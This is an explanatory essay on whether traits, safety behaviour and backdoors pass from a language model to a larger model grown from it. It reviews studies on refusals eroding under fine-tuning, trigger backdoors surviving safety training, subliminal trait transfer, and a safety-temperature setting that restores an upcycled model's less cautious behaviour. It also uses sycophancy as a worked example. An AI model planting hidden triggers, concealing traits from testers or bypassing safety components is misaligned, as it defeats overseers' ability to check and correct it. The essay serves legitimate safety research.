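We can learn more about dispositions, as opposed to skills, from studies that keep the model's size fixed. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of language models for research, describes an experiment that repeated part of a model's pretraining with altered text. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, had favoured sentences that fit social stereotypes, but after the altered training it favoured sentences that contradicted them. The test gives noisy results, but the experiment suggests that training on data that oppose a disposition can reverse it. The same training could presumably reverse the disposition in an exact child of the model.

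Safety behaviour can weaken unintentionally. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI systems that change over many updates. It reports that fine-tuning can make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing, and cites studies in which the fine-tuning data were harmless.

Planted backdoors seem harder to remove. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which models trained to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger still did so after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples.

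One plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary training affects refusals more than backdoors. Training a model to be helpful rewards it for answering, which can easily lead it to answer requests it used to refuse. A backdoor responds to a trigger that ordinary data almost never contain, so few updates affect it. If this is right, a well-hidden backdoor is among the dispositions most likely to pass from a parent to an exact child and persist there, while refusals are among the most easily lost. However, this is an inference from models that never changed size, and growth might make the difference larger or smaller.

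### Growing a model to make it safer

Engineers can also use growth to give a model a disposition that its parent lacked. *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this by upcycling a few layers of existing chat models.

They first found the layers whose internal values best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, three of them in Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they kept the original feed-forward block as a general expert and added copies of it as safety experts. They then froze the general expert and trained the safety experts and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In a second stage, they froze all the experts and trained only the router, adding 915 harmless requests so it would learn when to use each expert.

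The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning of the same models at their original size. A language model rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and the safety column gives the average share of responses that scored below 5, which is a lenient standard. XSTest measures whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests:

| Model | Safety | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
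| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 80.8 | 93.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 90.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UpSafe°C | 92.6 | 94.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 78.6 | 96.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UpSafe°C | 91.6 | 82.0 | 61.0 |

The grown models were safer than the fine-tuned ones and kept more of their general ability. However, the grown Qwen model was less likely than the original to answer harmless questions, so making it safer weakened another disposition. Growth alone doesn't account for the gain in safety. When Sun and colleagues upcycled Llama but trained it in a single stage, its safety score was 86.8, closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to the full method.

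The child retains its parent's less cautious behaviour. Sun and colleagues provide a setting, the safety temperature, that biases the router towards the safety experts or the general one while the model is in use. At the lowest setting, if the bias is strong enough, the router uses only the general expert in the upcycled layers. That expert and the rest of the network are unchanged, so the child then computes the same function as its parent. A test at the default setting would show a safer model, but whoever controls the setting could restore the parent's behaviour.

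### Traits that travel through training data

A parent can also influence a child if its outputs become part of the child's training data. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though the numbers had nothing to do with animals. The researchers called this subliminal learning. The transfer worked when teacher and student had started from the same weights, and mostly failed otherwise.

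Their theorem offers an explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step, d, which is a list of the changes to its weights. On some unrelated data, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J · d, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student now takes a small step to match the teacher's outputs on those data, its weights move in the direction Jᵀ · J · d. The overlap between the two steps is

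d · (Jᵀ · J · d) = |J · d|²

Because a square can't be negative, a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it is, whatever the data are about.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. A training step changes the teacher's weights by (1, 2). For the unrelated inputs 1 and 1, the teacher's output rises by 3, and a student trained to match it moves in the direction (3, 3). The overlap between the teacher's and student's directions is 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, the square of the rise in the teacher's output. For the inputs 2 and −1, the teacher's output doesn't change, so the student's weights don't either.

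The theorem doesn't directly cover a parent and a wider child, because their steps have different lengths. In the small network used earlier to introduce growth, the parent's step is a list of nine numbers and the wider child's is a list of 17, so the overlap between them isn't defined. If the child was widened by zero-filling, its weights include the parent's, and one could calculate the overlap for those weights alone. But the new weights also move, and the proof doesn't rule out their having the opposite effect.

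Ordinary growth doesn't involve this kind of learning, because the child trains on text rather than on its parent's outputs. It becomes relevant when a company uses the parent to write training data for the child, or combines growth with distillation.

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can pass between models of different sizes. They used two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which had no weights in common. They trained a teacher to favour an animal, had it write numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

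The effect was real but much weaker than within a single model:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 percentage points |

The 18% amounts to 1,703 runs, and chance would rarely produce more than about 400. The increase was large in a few runs, up to 44.8 points. Many of the strongest results came after so much training that the student had become worse at predicting text.

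Transfer was more consistent when the student generated its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them.

Much of this transfer seems to come through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which include "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. A grown child shares its starting weights with its parent, so transfer might be stronger than between these unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues didn't test a grown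 pair.

### Traits that fade over generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to favour owls, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on those numbers. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next. They call such a chain a lineage, but each model passes only data to the next, whereas a grown model inherits weights from the one before it. All the models were also the same size.

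When asked to choose an animal, the first model in each of the three chains mentioned owls in every answer. The average share fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the chains because their first models produced many usable numbers, so these rates may not be typical.

The decline is weak evidence about growth, because every generation starts again from a model without the trait. A grown model starts with its parent's weights, so its traits don't have to be passed on through numbers. But the study is relevant to testing grown models, because it shows that the system prompt can affect the result. Vo and colleagues trained all their students with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short instruction at the start of each conversation. When they removed it, the tenth generation mentioned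 owls in none of 180 answers, which might suggest that the trait had died out.

The models' internal values were still shifted in the same direction as the first model's on every test question. Vo and colleagues then added the average shift from a tenth-generation model to the internal values of the original Qwen, also without the system prompt. With this addition, Qwen mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers across the three chains.

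A tester who tried a larger model in only one setting could make the same mistake. Looking inside the model is harder after growth, though, because Vo and colleagues' method subtracts one model's internal values from another's, entry by entry, and a wider model has more entries than the smaller one it grew from. If the engineer widened it by copying, we know at the start which entries correspond, but further training may make the correspondence less exact.

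### Comparing three models

A direct test of inheritance needs at least three models: the parent, the grown child after continued training, and a model of the child's size trained from scratch on the same data. Researchers would give all three the same prompts and count how often each shows the trait. A simple measure of inheritance is how far the child lies from the scratch model towards the parent:

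inherited share = (child's rate − scratch model's rate) / (parent's rate − scratch model's rate)

Suppose the parent agrees with users' false statements 12% of the time, the child 11% and the scratch model 8%. The share is (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 3/4, so the child is three quarters of the way from the scratch model to the parent. Comparing only the parent and child would suggest that the child inherited nearly all of this behaviour, but a model with no parent already agrees 8% of the time.

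Measuring differences this small takes a lot of data. With 1,000 prompts per model, sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 12% to more than 100%. With 10,000 prompts, the range would be about 55% to 95%. Training runs also differ by chance, so researchers would have to repeat each one several times. The measure is useless if the parent and the scratch model have nearly the same rate, because it divides by the difference between them.

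A scratch model can be trained on "the same data" as the child in two senses. If it is trained only on the text used in the child's continued training, the difference between the two models shows what the child gained through its parent's weights, including whatever the parent had learned from its own data. If it is also trained on the parent's data, the comparison is stricter, because any remaining difference must come from something else, such as the parent's random starting weights, the order in which the parent learned, or the growth itself.

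To tell these apart, researchers could add a fourth model, the parent kept at its original size and given the same continued training. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) includes this control in its experiments on growing recommendation models, which predict what a user will want to see or buy. Suppose the fourth model in the invented example ends at 11%, like the child. Then continued training, rather than growth, probably caused the drop from 12%. If the fourth model ends at 9%, growth seems to have helped the trait survive.

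Overall rates can also hide differences. Suppose that the parent shows the trait on 120 of 1,000 prompts and the child on 110. If the two were unrelated, they would share about 13 of those prompts by chance. Sharing 90 would be much better evidence of inheritance, provided that the scratch model shares far fewer. (Some prompts bring out the trait in almost any model.)

In the cleanest version of this test, researchers would train two copies of a parent and give only the second a harmless habit that ordinary text would never teach, such as ending an answer with a particular nonsense word whenever the question mentions a certain town. They would then grow both copies with the same operator and give both children the same continued training. If only the second copy's child has the habit, it must have come from the parent, because both children went through the same duplication and saw the same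 new data. Gong and colleagues make a related point in their safety survey, where they say that similar failures in several descendants don't establish transmission unless someone also traces where the failures came from.

Researchers could repeat this with several growth factors to see whether a larger factor dilutes the parent's habits, and with an exact and an inexact operator to see whether exactness at the start still matters after long training. They could also test the children before and after post-training, since that is when a company would most want to know whether an old habit remains. None of this requires large models, and the ones Lok used would probably be enough for a first attempt.
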